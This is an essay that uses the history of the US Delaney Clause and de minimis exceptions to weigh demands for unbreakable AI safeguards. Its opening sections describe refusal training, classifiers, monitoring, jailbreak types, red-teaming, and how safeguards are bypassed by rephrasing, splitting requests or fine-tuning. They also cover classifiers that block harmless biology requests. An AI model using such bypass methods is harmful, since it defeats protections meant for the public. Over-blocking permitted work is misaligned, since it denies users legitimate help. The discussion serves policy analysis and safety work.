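# What zero-risk safety laws teach about demanding unbreakable AI safeguards

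## What it means to demand a safeguard that cannot be broken

A zero-risk standard is a legal rule that forbids a hazard at any level, however small the risk or high the cost of removing it. The best-known example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, a provision of US food law that bars any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Most safety laws allow some risk. For example, governments license cars, which kill people every day, but regulate their brakes and seat belts.

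In June 2026, US officials made a similar demand about artificial intelligence. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays press accounts that they were insisting Anthropic give its new model, Claude Fable 5, guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts replied that people can bypass the protections of every current model, and that no technical fix is known. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) presents the same idea as one option, with the caveat that perfect resistance may be impossible.

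Nearly seventy years of zero-risk law offer evidence about what happens when a law or an official demands perfection from a protective measure, and whether another kind of rule would protect people better. That evidence is limited to what agencies, courts and companies do when a rule leaves no room for a small risk. The legal cases prove nothing about AI itself, because people who attack AI models adapt to the safeguards, unlike a food additive under inspection.

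### What the safeguards are

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. Developers need safeguards because a model trained on a lot of text learns dangerous things along with useful ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the common safeguards in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) and is fairly frank about their weaknesses. Four of these safeguards matter most here.

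Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers show it examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. This changes how the model behaves but leaves its underlying capability intact. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training. A user who cannot retrain the model may still get an answer by rephrasing the request, splitting it into steps or hiding it in another context.

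A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It typically estimates the probability that a text is harmful, and the developer chooses the cut-off for blocking. A lower cut-off catches more harm but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Fable 5's safeguards affected many harmless requests at launch, when Anthropic deliberately diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's rules to let benign uses through. It explained that it had started with broad rules because the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

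Access limits determine who may use which version of a model. For example, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Monitoring searches stored traffic for patterns that don't show up in any single request, such as an attack spread over many innocent-looking questions. This requires keeping the data, so Anthropic began retaining all traffic from these two models for 30 days, which is a real imposition on business customers who would rather it kept nothing.

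Developers stack these measures, a strategy they call defence in depth. The purpose, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is to limit the impact when an individual safeguard fails. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose that refusal training and a classifier together let through one attack in a hundred. An attacker who can make a hundred independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. If monitoring leads the company to close the account after three tries, the chance drops to about 3%. The barrier is no stronger than before, but the attacker gets fewer goes at it. (Real tries are not independent, since attackers learn from each refusal and can open new accounts, so nobody should take the figures literally.)

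Even the 3% is not zero. The risk that remains after all safety measures are in place is called residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to estimate it. These combine data on how much effort it takes to beat the safeguards with experts' guesses about how many attackers there are and how hard they would try. The guesses seem less reliable than the data.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

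A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they get the model to produce, and much of the argument about unbreakable safeguards depends on that difference.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks requests from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. The company sets its classifiers to start blocking well before the harmful end, so they also block a band of requests that are probably fine, which it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets little through except requests in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak uses one technique to unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, which makes it far more useful to an attacker, who can reuse it from one step of an attack to the next.

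Computer security shows why the line is hard to draw. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic puts writing ransomware at the harmful end and debugging at the harmless end. Penetration testing falls between them, because the specialist breaks into a client's systems using the same steps as a criminal and only the client's permission makes it different. Searching for software flaws that other widely available tools can already find is nearer the harmless end, but Fable 5's classifiers still block a large fraction of these requests as part of the safety margin. Someone who tricks the model into finding such a flaw has therefore bypassed a safeguard without gaining anything they couldn't have got elsewhere.

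A rule that treated every bypass as a violation, harmful or not, would favour developers that block less. When a developer widens its safety margin, it blocks more harmless requests, which creates more ways to bypass the safeguard without hurting anybody.

Anthropic clearly has an interest in terms that let it call a breach minor. But outsiders don't have to take the company's word for the distinction, because they can check whether a weaker model gives the same answer to the same request.

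The threshold for "universal" is less clear. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models resist misuse, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one tested area of misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* applies the word to a method that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards, and gives no figure. A technique that worked on half of all harmful requests in every area would fall below the leaderboard's threshold but could easily meet Anthropic's description. So "no universal jailbreaks" means little until someone defines "universal".

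Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which is testing by people or programs who try to defeat a safeguard. Red-teamers may be staff, employees of specialist firms, or members of the public who answer a "bug bounty", an offer of payment for each weakness reported. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so that the results err on the cautious side. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Hours of failed attack are therefore an unreliable measure of a safeguard's strength, because the result depends heavily on who is attacking.

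### Four kinds of safety rule

Legislators have several ways of saying how safe is safe enough.

A **zero-risk** rule forbids a hazard outright. Hungary, for instance, allows drivers no alcohol in their blood, so a driver with a trace of it breaks the law even if it doesn't affect their driving. Such rules are attractive because everybody understands them and there is no threshold to lobby over.

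A **negligible-risk** rule allows a hazard if the danger is too small to matter. A common type of household smoke detector contains a speck of radioactive americium. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets people own one without a licence because the dose they receive is tiny. A zero-risk rule about radioactive material in the home would ban these detectors, and some people would die in fires as a result.

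The British approach, **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP), has no fixed endpoint. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. In a warehouse where forklift trucks and people on foot share a floor, for example, the employer will have to pay for barriers and marked walkways. If barriers have already made a collision very unlikely, the employer will probably not have to rebuild the warehouse so that trucks and people never meet.

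A **technology-based** rule requires the protection that the best current practice already achieves, without specifying a level of risk. US law regulates town sewage in roughly this way. Treatment plants must meet limits that the Environmental Protection Agency derived from the performance of an established process in which bacteria break down the waste. This approach does not require an estimate of how many swimmers downstream may fall ill.

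These rules differ in how much a regulator has to know. To enforce a zero-risk rule, an inspector only has to detect the hazard. Under a negligible-risk rule, the regulator has to estimate the danger and decide what counts as trivial. Under ALARP, the regulator has to know both the danger and the cost of reducing it, which usually means arguing with the company, since the company knows the costs. Under a technology-based rule, the regulator can know very little about risk, as long as it knows what good practitioners do. This looks attractive for AI, where risk estimates are poor, but the best current practice may still not be good enough.

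Applied to jailbreaks, a zero-risk rule would forbid any model that can be jailbroken. A negligible-risk rule would tolerate jailbreaks that give an attacker almost nothing. Under ALARP, a developer would keep adding safeguards until the expense and false positives from the next one grossly outweighed the harm it prevented. A technology-based rule would require every developer to match the best-defended models on the market.

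### Three demands that sound alike

"It must be safe" can mean that a hazard is absent, that a safeguard never fails, or that a developer can prove it never will. People easily confuse these meanings, but each requires something different.

A manufacturer can comply with the Delaney Clause by leaving the additive out, and a chemist can check that it is absent. The AI equivalent is a model that lacks the dangerous capability and so needs no safeguard. Developers try to build such models, mainly by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum gives reasons to doubt that filtering is enough. A model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Much of this material also has good uses. For example, the biology that could help somebody modify a pathogen also helps others make vaccines.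 The overlap is even greater in cybersecurity, because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it.

Someone who demands that a safeguard never fail accepts that the hazard exists and insists that it always be contained. A developer could trivially comply by switching the model off or having it refuse everything, so the demand is only interesting for a model that remains useful. Anthropic wrote at Fable 5's launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible. Its stated aim was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. This approach assumes that failures can be managed, and anyone who believes that a single failure could be catastrophic has grounds to find it inadequate.

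A demand for proof concerns what the developer can show, and a safeguard might hold for as long as the model is in use even if its developer could not prove beforehand that it would. One working jailbreak refutes the claim that a safeguard never fails, but a thousand hours of testing without one does not prove it. Where its testers found no universal jailbreak, *AI Security Leaderboard* sensibly reports the minimum that a systematic attacker using the same method would probably have to spend to find one, and leaves open that the true cost could be far higher.

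The phrase in the press accounts, "guardrails that can't be bypassed", most naturally means that the safeguard must never fail. But an official who must decide this week whether a model may go on sale cannot observe whether its safeguard will ever fail. They can ask for a proof, or set a test and a pass mark. If they choose the test, they accept some residual risk, whether or not they admit it, and must still decide how much is acceptable.

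## How the Delaney Clause turned any cancer finding into a ban

In the Delaney Clause, Congress decided in advance to accept no risk from an additive that causes cancer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves additives, only had to determine which substances cause cancer. The clause's wording has barely changed since 1958, but the rule has become much stricter in practice. The same could happen to any rule that allows none of something people keep getting better at detecting.

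### How the rule works

A company may not put a new additive in food until the FDA issues a regulation permitting it, which requires data establishing that the proposed use is safe. The Delaney Clause adds a condition to this test, that "no additive shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to ..." (U.S. Code, 2013). The ban also applies if an additive is found to induce cancer in other tests that are "appropriate for the evaluation of the safety of food additives".

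The rule applies only to food additives, but that category includes more than ingredients. Richard Merrill, a law professor and former chief counsel of the FDA, pointed out in the late 1970s that the clause also covers substances likely to migrate into food from its packaging. He expected this to become the clause's most disruptive use.

Next, the FDA has to find that the substance induces cancer. This is the only step that calls for scientific judgement. Officials can decide that a study was badly run, that the tumours arose by chance, or that injecting a chemical under a rat's skin reveals little about eating it. A university laboratory's paper, however alarming, has no legal effect until the FDA accepts its conclusion.

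In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit described the version of the clause for colour additives as having the form "if A, then B". Once the FDA finds that a dye induces cancer, it has no discretion left and must refuse approval. For every other hazard, the neighbouring paragraph of the statute directs the agency to consider factors such as probable exposure and cumulative effects.

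The FDA can't consider the dose or the benefits of a carcinogenic additive, for different reasons. With an ordinary poison, toxicologists find the largest dose that does animals no harm and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, and the FDA permits people to eat up to that amount. The Delaney Clause rules out this calculation because it bans any additive found to cause cancer, whatever the dose. Merrill explains that the FDA may give no weight to the economic benefits of any additive, carcinogenic or not. So if Congress repealed the clause, the FDA could consider the size of the risk, but it still couldn't accept a few cancers in exchange for cheaper food.

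Suppose an additive gives cancer to one in every 10,000 people who eat it, or about 33,000 people if all Americans did. If researchers gave 50 rats an equally risky dose, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one extra tumour. It would be too expensive to test hundreds of thousands of rats, so researchers feed a few dozen of them roughly as much as they can tolerate. This is a sensible way to look for a hazard, but to learn anything about people from the results, somebody has to estimate what happens at doses thousands of times lower. Under the Delaney Clause, that estimate has no bearing on whether the additive is banned.

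Congress enacted the rule in three places. The 1958 clause covers food additives, and a 1960 clause covers colour additives, including dyes in products nobody swallows, such as face powder. The third covers drugs for animals that people eat, and has had its own section of the law since 1968. Merrill calls the language of all three functionally identical, but in 1962 Congress added an important exception for livestock. Farmers may use a carcinogen if it doesn't harm the animal and if inspectors, using a government-approved method, find no residue of it in the meat, milk or eggs.

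### What Congress knew about carcinogens

James Delaney, a Democratic congressman from New York, chaired a two-year House investigation into chemicals in food. Its 1952 report included testimony from the National Cancer Institute that many chemicals cause cancer in animals, and that anyone assessing a food chemical should first test it for this in several species. The institute was asking for tests, but the clause's supporters assumed that a positive test justified a total ban, as the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) notes. They also tended to assume that whatever causes cancer in animals causes it in people.

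The FDA opposed the clause, arguing that its own bill already required additives to be without hazard, so there was no need to single out cancer. The House committee seems to have agreed at first, because the bill it reported in July 1958 contained no such clause. Over the next two weeks, Delaney persuaded the committee to add one. The FDA's parent department withdrew its objection in a letter that still called it "anomalous" to single out one class of diseases. The department feared that Delaney's draft would cover any cancer in any test animal by any route of administration, so it got the wording narrowed, which is how the phrase about "appropriate" tests entered the clause.

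Congress acted in a hurry. When the committee's chairman presented the bill on the House floor on 13 August, his prepared explanation described the version without the clause. Only one member, A. L. Miller of Nebraska, openly opposed it, arguing that "it would be impossible to administer". Both chambers passed the bill by large margins. This history makes it hard to treat the 1958 text as a considered view of cancer risk.

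When the House committee considered the colour clause of 1960, it heard from many witnesses who wanted a softer rule, according to the D.C. Circuit. Some thought scientists could establish safe levels. Others wanted the ban to cover only colours that cause cancer in amounts reasonably related to their actual use. One group proposed letting the FDA permit a minute quantity after a panel of scientists had judged it probably harmless. The committee rejected all of these alternatives because they would "weaken the present anticancer clause".

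The committee preferred the testimony of Arthur Flemming, the secretary whose department included the FDA. Flemming said that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of any carcinogen, so officials would have no basis for using discretion if they had it. He added that because people already can't avoid some carcinogens, it was more important not to add others on purpose. If eating these substances is a gamble, he asked, "why should we take that risk?"

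This argument is better than the clause's critics usually admit. If nobody can estimate a risk, and avoiding it means losing only a shade of pink, a ban is reasonable. But the argument weakens as scientists learn to estimate risks, and also when people badly want the substance. Flemming more or less conceded the first point. Only Congress could change the rule, but he promised that the department would ask it for the power to set safe levels once there was a sound basis for them.

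### Why the rule became stricter

When Congress passed the clause, chemists could typically detect a contaminant in food at about one part per million. Their instruments then became roughly a thousand times more sensitive every fifteen years. The figures below are orders of magnitude for substances that are fairly easy to measure, and detection limits vary a lot by chemical and food.

| Decade | Smallest trace chemists could typically find | The same trace in a kilogram of food |
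|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1 part per million | 1 milligram |
| 1960s | 10 to 100 parts per billion | 10 to 100 micrograms |
| 1970s | 1 part per billion | 1 microgram |
| 1980s | 1 part per trillion | 1 nanogram |
| 1990s onwards | below 1 part per trillion | less than a nanogram |

Even at the later detection limit of one part per trillion, a kilogram of food still contains about three trillion molecules of a typical additive. "None" has always meant "none that we can find", and the amount that can go undetected has shrunk about a millionfold since 1958.

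The livestock exception shows the effect most clearly because it depends explicitly on what inspectors find. Cattle farmers used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to fatten their animals. DES causes cancer, but farmers could use it as long as the approved test found no residue in the meat. In the early 1970s, government scientists fed cattle DES with a radioactive label, which made it much easier to trace, and found it in livers that would have passed the approved test. Cattle had probably been carrying these residues all along. The FDA moved to ban the hormone in 1972 and 1973, lost in court because it had held no hearing, and succeeded in banning it in 1979.

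Better detection also matters for packaging, because a plastic becomes a food additive once there is reason to expect some of it in the food. It matters for impurities too, because a chemist with a sensitive enough instrument can find a trace of some carcinogen in many products that nobody had worried about.

The Delaney Clause became so strict partly because scientists ran more cancer tests, though the usual explanation is that they got better at detecting chemicals in food. Better detection made no difference for ingredients like saccharin, which manufacturers added to diet drinks deliberately. For these, the rule tightened because of the testing. From the 1970s the US government fed hundreds of chemicals to rats and mice at high doses, and in 1990 the biochemists Bruce Ames and Lois Gold reported that about half of the chemicals tested this way caused cancer. Congress had written the rule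 for what it thought was a small group of unusually dangerous substances, but it applied to many more than Congress had expected.

A rule requiring that testers find no jailbreaks would become harder to meet in the same way. Red-teamers improve every year, so a model that complied in January could violate the rule by June, even though neither had changed.

### Sweeteners, flavourings and a red dye

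The first famous ban was on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener. In a study that finished in 1969, researchers fed rats a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin. Of the 80 rats on the highest dose, 2,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, eight developed bladder tumours. A 70-kilogram person would have to eat 175 grams of sweetener a day to match that dose. The government announced in October 1969 that cyclamate had to come off the market. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence did not show cyclamate to be carcinogenic by itself, although it might promote other cancers. The US ban is still in force, though Europeans still use the sweetener.

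Saccharin, which had been in the same mixture, faced a ban in 1977. In a Canadian study, two generations of rats had eaten it as 5% of their diet, and males in the second generation developed bladder tumours. On 9 March the FDA announced that it would propose a ban, and acknowledged that a person would need to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to consume as much. The public was furious. With cyclamate gone, saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the US market, and diabetics in particular relied on it. That November Congress prohibited the FDA from banning saccharin for 18 months and required a warning label instead.

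Congress kept renewing the moratorium. Researchers eventually traced the tumours to a reaction in rats' urine that doesn't occur in people. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. In 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress stopped requiring the warning label.

The evidence from rats was of much the same kind for both sweeteners, but only cyclamate had a substitute. Saccharin's benefit counted in the end only because enough people complained to Congress. An equally harmless substance with fewer supporters would have disappeared from the market. At the request of seven members of Congress, its auditors examined whether the clause itself needed modifying. Their report, GAO (1981), set out several alternative ways of making these decisions, but Congress adopted none of them for food additives in general.

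In October 2018 the FDA withdrew its approval of six synthetic flavourings after environmental and consumer groups petitioned it to do so. *Food Additive Reform*, a Food and Drug Law Institute article that argues for repealing the clause, says the agency went to great lengths to show that the flavourings posed no risk to public health, then removed them because the clause left it no choice. In government tests of myrcene, one of the six, rats received between 250 and 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, five days a week for up to two years. For a 70-kilogram person, that would be roughly 17 to 70 grams a day, while manufacturers use only traces.

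Myrcene also occurs naturally in hops, and pulegone, another of the six, occurs in mint. The FDA's decision didn't restrict these natural sources, so people can still consume the same molecules in beer and mint tea. By the FDA's own assessment, then, the ban protected nobody. It probably didn't cost companies much either, since they had two years to find other flavourings.

The dye Red No. 3, which colours sweets and cocktail cherries, took the longest to ban. Male rats that ate it as 4% of their diet developed thyroid tumours, and in 1990 the FDA ended its approval for cosmetics and for drugs applied to the skin. Those uses had only a provisional listing, a temporary status that Congress created in 1960 for colours already on the market. The approval for food was permanent, and ending it required a separate proceeding, which the FDA said it would begin but didn't. Companies could therefore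 keep using the dye in food for another 35 years.

The FDA banned Red Dye No. 3 in January 2025, in response to a petition from organisations led by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that still cites the decision in its evidence to Congress. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye. The agency explained that the tumours arose through a hormonal mechanism specific to male rats, and that it had no evidence of the same effect in people. But in the Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Moves to Ban Red Dye No. 3*, the group's chemicals policy director says the ban will reduce health harms. It might, but the ban isn't evidence of a health benefit, because the Delaney Clause required the FDA to impose it either way.

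The long delay reveals a gap in the clause, which sets no deadline for the FDA to make a finding or act on one. In practice, a ban depends on somebody pushing for it. The preservative BHA is a current example. According to *FDA Targets Food Chemicals*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, a 1990 petition linked BHA to forestomach tumours in animals, and the government's list of carcinogens has included it since 1991. The FDA doubted that the tumours were relevant to people, who have no forestomach. BHA is still in food, and the FDA began a new review of it in 2026.

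### The clause in 2026

The FDA used the clause again on 9 November 2026, when it withdrew approval for methylene chloride, a solvent better known from paint stripper, in the ink used to mark fruit and vegetables. The clause required this because the solvent causes cancer in laboratory animals (FDA, 2026). On the same day, the agency withdrew permission to use methylene chloride and two other solvents in making three food colours, including paprika extract, because the colour manufacturers' association had shown that the industry had already abandoned these uses. Both decisions take effect on 11 January 2027.

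Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reports that consumer groups still see technicalities that could let carcinogens into food. One reason is that the November decisions cover only colours. Separate rules on food additives have long let coffee companies use methylene chloride to remove caffeine. According to PRIA's *Benzene and Friends May Finally Exit U.S. Food Additives*, a summary of a federal notice, the FDA took further comments until 29 June 2026 on a petition to remove methylene chloride and three other solvents from those rules. The need for further comments suggests that the clause works less automatically than its wording implies.

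### What falls outside the clause

Substances that experts generally recognise as safe, known as GRAS, are outside the legal definition of a food additive, as Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* notes, so they avoid the Delaney Clause. Congress created this exemption in 1958 so that companies could use vinegar and other familiar ingredients without a full approval. In principle a carcinogen shouldn't stay exempt for long, because experts will stop recognising it as safe. This happened to cyclamate, which became subject to the clause when the government removed it from the GRAS list.

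In practice, a company can decide that an ingredient is GRAS and start selling it without telling the FDA. The agency is unlikely to be able to make a cancer finding about an ingredient it doesn't know about. In August 2026 it proposed requiring companies to notify it. But Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) points out that companies could keep selling the ingredient while the FDA reviewed the notice, and that there would be no new penalty for failing to send one. Comments on the proposal are due by 9 December.

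The definition also excludes uses that the government had sanctioned before the 1958 law. The best-known case is nitrite, which gives bacon its colour and helps prevent botulism. The Department of Agriculture had approved it for curing meat in the 1920s. When a study in the late 1970s linked nitrite to cancer in rats, this earlier approval gave regulators discretion that they didn't have with saccharin. They dropped the idea of a ban after other pathologists failed to confirm the result.

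Colours get no exemption for being "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS), which helps explain why so many of the substances banned under the clause have been dyes. The clause does not cover carcinogens that occur naturally in a food, because they are not additives. A separate, more flexible law covered pesticides on raw crops from 1954, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues in processed food from the clause.

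The FDA's August proposal would also expand an exemption for tiny exposures. The agency can currently exempt a packaging chemical from the additive rules if it makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet, unless it is a known or suspected carcinogen. Food Packaging Forum's *US government proposes mandatory GRAS notification, advances definition of ultra-processed foods* (2026) describes the new version, which would also cover substances that companies add directly to food. The limit would become 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. For a 60-kilogram adult this is 1.5 micrograms, the same as the current limit, but for a 15-kilogram child it is a quarter of that. A carcinogenic impurity would be allowed if it raised a person's lifetime cancer risk by no more than one in a million.

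A bill in Congress would go further by changing what counts as an additive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026), which the Florida Republican Kat Cammack introduced in April, opens by excluding "common food ingredients" from the definition. The bill would presumably exempt those ingredients from the 1958 clause without changing the clause's wording. Critics quoted in FoodNavigator-USA's *FRESH Act of 2026 explained* (2026) worry that it would weaken federal oversight and stop states from restricting additives on their own.

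## De minimis exceptions: when trivial risks could be ignored

US agencies have often tried to avoid banning a product over a risk too small to matter. Their lawyers relied on the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." A de minimis exception is a reading of a law that lets an agency ignore such risks. Courts accepted some of these exceptions and refused others, and the size of the risk explains little of the difference.

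### The doctrine

The usual starting point is *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required large new sources of pollution to get a permit before construction. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted those that would emit less than 50 tons of any pollutant a year. Without the exemption, it expected about 2,400 applications from these sources, and it thought reviewing them would cost far more than the small reduction in pollution was worth.

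Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, wrote that an agency can probably ignore trivial matters "unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid". But the agency has to show that enforcing the rule would achieve nothing, or almost nothing. It can't use the doctrine to avoid enforcement that would do some good but cost more than it's worth. The EPA had argued mainly from cost, so the court sent the exemption back.

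This makes a de minimis exception much narrower than ALARP, under which cost always counts. Leventhal didn't explain what makes a law extraordinarily rigid, so later judges had to work that out.

### How a risk comes to be "one in a million"

Before an agency can call a cancer risk trivial, it has to estimate it. The basic calculation is:

lifetime risk = potency × average daily dose

Potency is the extra lifetime chance of cancer for each unit of daily dose. The FDA made this calculation for D&C Green No. 5, a dye used in shampoo, aftershave and a few medicines. The dye contains traces of p-toluidine, a chemical left over from its manufacture that causes liver tumours in mice.

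In the Federal Register (1982), the government's official journal, the FDA estimated that a person's exposure to the dye would average no more than 10 milligrams a day over a lifetime, and that p-toluidine would make up at most 5 parts per million of the dye. Multiplying these two limits gives the dose, 50 nanograms of p-toluidine a day.

The potency estimate came from a study in which researchers fed p-toluidine to groups of 25 mice of each sex. Relative to body weight, even the mice on the lower dose ate roughly 100 million times as much as the FDA expected people to take in. Estimating the human risk therefore requires an assumption about what happens between the two doses. The simplest is that risk is proportional to dose, so that half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is perfectly safe. The FDA tried two procedures, and the choice between them alone changed the upper limit of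 the lifetime risk tenfold, from 1 in 300 million to 1 in 30 million, according to the 6th Circuit's *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984).

If risk rises in proportion to dose, the higher estimate means each microgram a day adds a risk of about 1 in 1.5 million. A person would have to take in 1.5 micrograms a day, 30 times the FDA's estimate, to reach a risk of one in a million.

The FDA admitted that nobody could confidently predict the true risk at such low doses. But it argued that cautious models still give an upper limit because they probably exaggerate the danger, so the agency could rely on an estimate that was tiny even when exaggerated. This is a good argument as long as the models do overestimate the risk.

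The one-in-a-million line has no basis in the biology of cancer. In 1961 two statisticians at the National Cancer Institute, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, suggested treating a risk of one in 100 million as virtually safe. The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 for drug residues in meat, then moved to one in a million a few years later. The EPA also used one in a million for hazardous waste. If all 330 million Americans faced that lifetime risk, about 330 would get cancer from it, or four or five a year.

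The D.C. Circuit repeated some comparisons that the cosmetics industry had supplied. Eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk if each peanut contains the permitted level of a natural mould toxin. So does spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation. The average male smoker's risk is more than 200,000 times greater.

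### "No residue" in meat

The FDA first needed such a line for the 1962 exception for livestock drugs, known as the DES proviso after the hormone it was written for. The exception depends on an approved test finding "no residue" in the food, and every test has a limit below which it detects nothing. Richard Cooper, the agency's chief counsel in the late 1970s, points out in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) that nobody could have used the exception if the FDA had insisted on proof of total absence.

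To decide how sensitive a test had to be, the FDA calculated the concentration of drug residue in a person's whole diet that would pose no significant risk. It then used estimates of how much of each animal product people eat to set a limit for each product. The drug's manufacturer had to supply a test that could reliably detect the residue at that limit.

The agency's rules also treated anything under the limit as "no residue", even if the test had detected it. The FDA and the EPA asked the Justice Department whether this was legal. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) concluded that the FDA could not treat a residue as none once the approved test had detected it. The FDA could still reject a test that was too crude to detect a significant risk, and it didn't have to adopt a more sensitive test whenever chemists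 invented one.

Oddly, the FDA may approve a test that stops working just below the limit, but it may not use a better test and ignore what it detects. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded that the two approaches might have the same practical effect, but held that Congress had chosen the first.

When Congress chose the exception, it had some idea that tests would improve. Flemming, the health secretary, had assured industry in 1960 that the government wouldn't pursue ever more sensitive tests without a scientific need. In 1962 Representative Leonor Sullivan warned the House that new tests often reveal residues that older ones had missed. The government had recently spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market for this reason. Sullivan proposed deleting the exception, but the House rejected her amendment.

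### Traces from a plastic bottle

In the 1970s Monsanto and other companies wanted to sell soft drinks in bottles made from acrylonitrile, an unbreakable plastic. A little of the raw chemical stays in the bottle wall and can seep into the drink. The FDA at first allowed up to 300 parts per billion to seep in. After tests showed harm in laboratory animals, it moved to ban the bottles.

The manufacturers then produced a better bottle, and a test that could detect 10 parts per billion found no acrylonitrile in the liquid. The FDA banned this bottle too. It calculated from how older bottles behaved that some acrylonitrile must be getting into the liquid at levels too low to measure. That made the chemical a food additive, and nobody had shown it to be safe. Cooper notes that the agency couldn't consider the injuries plastic bottles would prevent by replacing glass.

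The manufacturers' challenge led to *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), another D.C. Circuit opinion by Leventhal. Any two substances in contact will exchange a few molecules under the second law of thermodynamics, so if one molecule were enough to make something a food additive, every food container would be one. Leventhal held that the FDA must find, with a fair degree of confidence, that a substance enters food in "more than insignificant amounts" before treating it as an additive. The agency could also decline to treat a substance as an additive if the traces were too small to raise any safety concern, provided it gave its reasons.

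The manufacturers won only in part. While the case was pending, chemists had learned to detect a hundredth of the earlier limit, and the judges accepted that the bottle the FDA had examined leaked. But they sent the decision back to the FDA because its commissioner seemed to think he had no choice, and because a bottle with even less leftover chemical might hold it so tightly that none escaped. The FDA later approved acrylonitrile containers.

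Under this exception, a trace can be too small to make a substance a food additive, so the Delaney Clause's ban on carcinogenic food additives doesn't apply to it. The exception also goes further than the DES proviso in one respect, because it lets the FDA ignore a substance it knows is present.

### Hair dye and impure colours

Colours were harder to exempt because manufacturers add them on purpose. The FDA made its first exception in 1980 for lead acetate, the colouring in the hair dye Grecian Formula. Lead causes cancer in animals that eat it. But for products people don't swallow, the colour clause refers to tests "appropriate" for that use, and the FDA decided that feeding studies weren't appropriate for a hair dye.

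The manufacturer had paid for a radioactive tracer study, which found that about half a microgram of lead entered the body with each application. A normal person's bloodstream already held 35 micrograms or more. The FDA put the cancer risk well below one in a million and said that such an unusual combination of facts would rarely, if ever, come up again. Cooper regards this as the point when the agency began asking whether a carcinogen was safe instead of whether it was present.

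In 1976 and 1977 the FDA removed several colours from the market, including carbon black and graphite, because they contained or probably contained a carcinogenic impurity. It made exceptions for lead and arsenic, which contaminate almost everything. Without those exceptions, it would have had to ban every additive. In 1982 it adopted what became known as the constituents policy, which applies the Delaney Clause only to an additive as a whole. If the whole additive doesn't cause cancer in animals, the FDA judges the impurity under the ordinary safety requirement of a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

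Green No. 5 shows why the agency wanted this change. The old test for p-toluidine in the dye could not detect less than about 250 parts per million, and had detected none. At the FDA's request, the industry supplied a method sensitive to 0.1 parts per million, which detected roughly 0.6 to 2.5 parts per million. The dye had not changed, but under the old policy this discovery would probably have ended its use.

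The FDA first had to find that the dye as a whole didn't cause cancer, and the evidence was mixed. Male mice on the highest dose had more liver tumours than untreated mice, and the difference was statistically significant once the agency adjusted for early deaths. An outside panel called the evidence equivocal. One member suggested comparing the result with tumour rates in untreated mice from earlier studies, and the FDA found that it fell within the normal range. The tumours were also no more advanced than those in untreated mice, so the agency attributed the excess to chance. That may well be right, but other officials could have concluded from the same study that the dye caused cancer and banned it.

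Glenn Scott argued that the Delaney Clause forbids a colour that contains any amount of a carcinogen. The 6th Circuit disagreed in 1984, because Congress had listed impurities among the factors the FDA should consider when judging general safety but had left them out of the clause.

The law clearly distinguishes a dye from its impurities, but that distinction is doubtful biologically. If p-toluidine causes cancer, a dye that contains it presumably does too, but too rarely for a study of a few hundred mice to show it.

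### The packaging threshold of 1995

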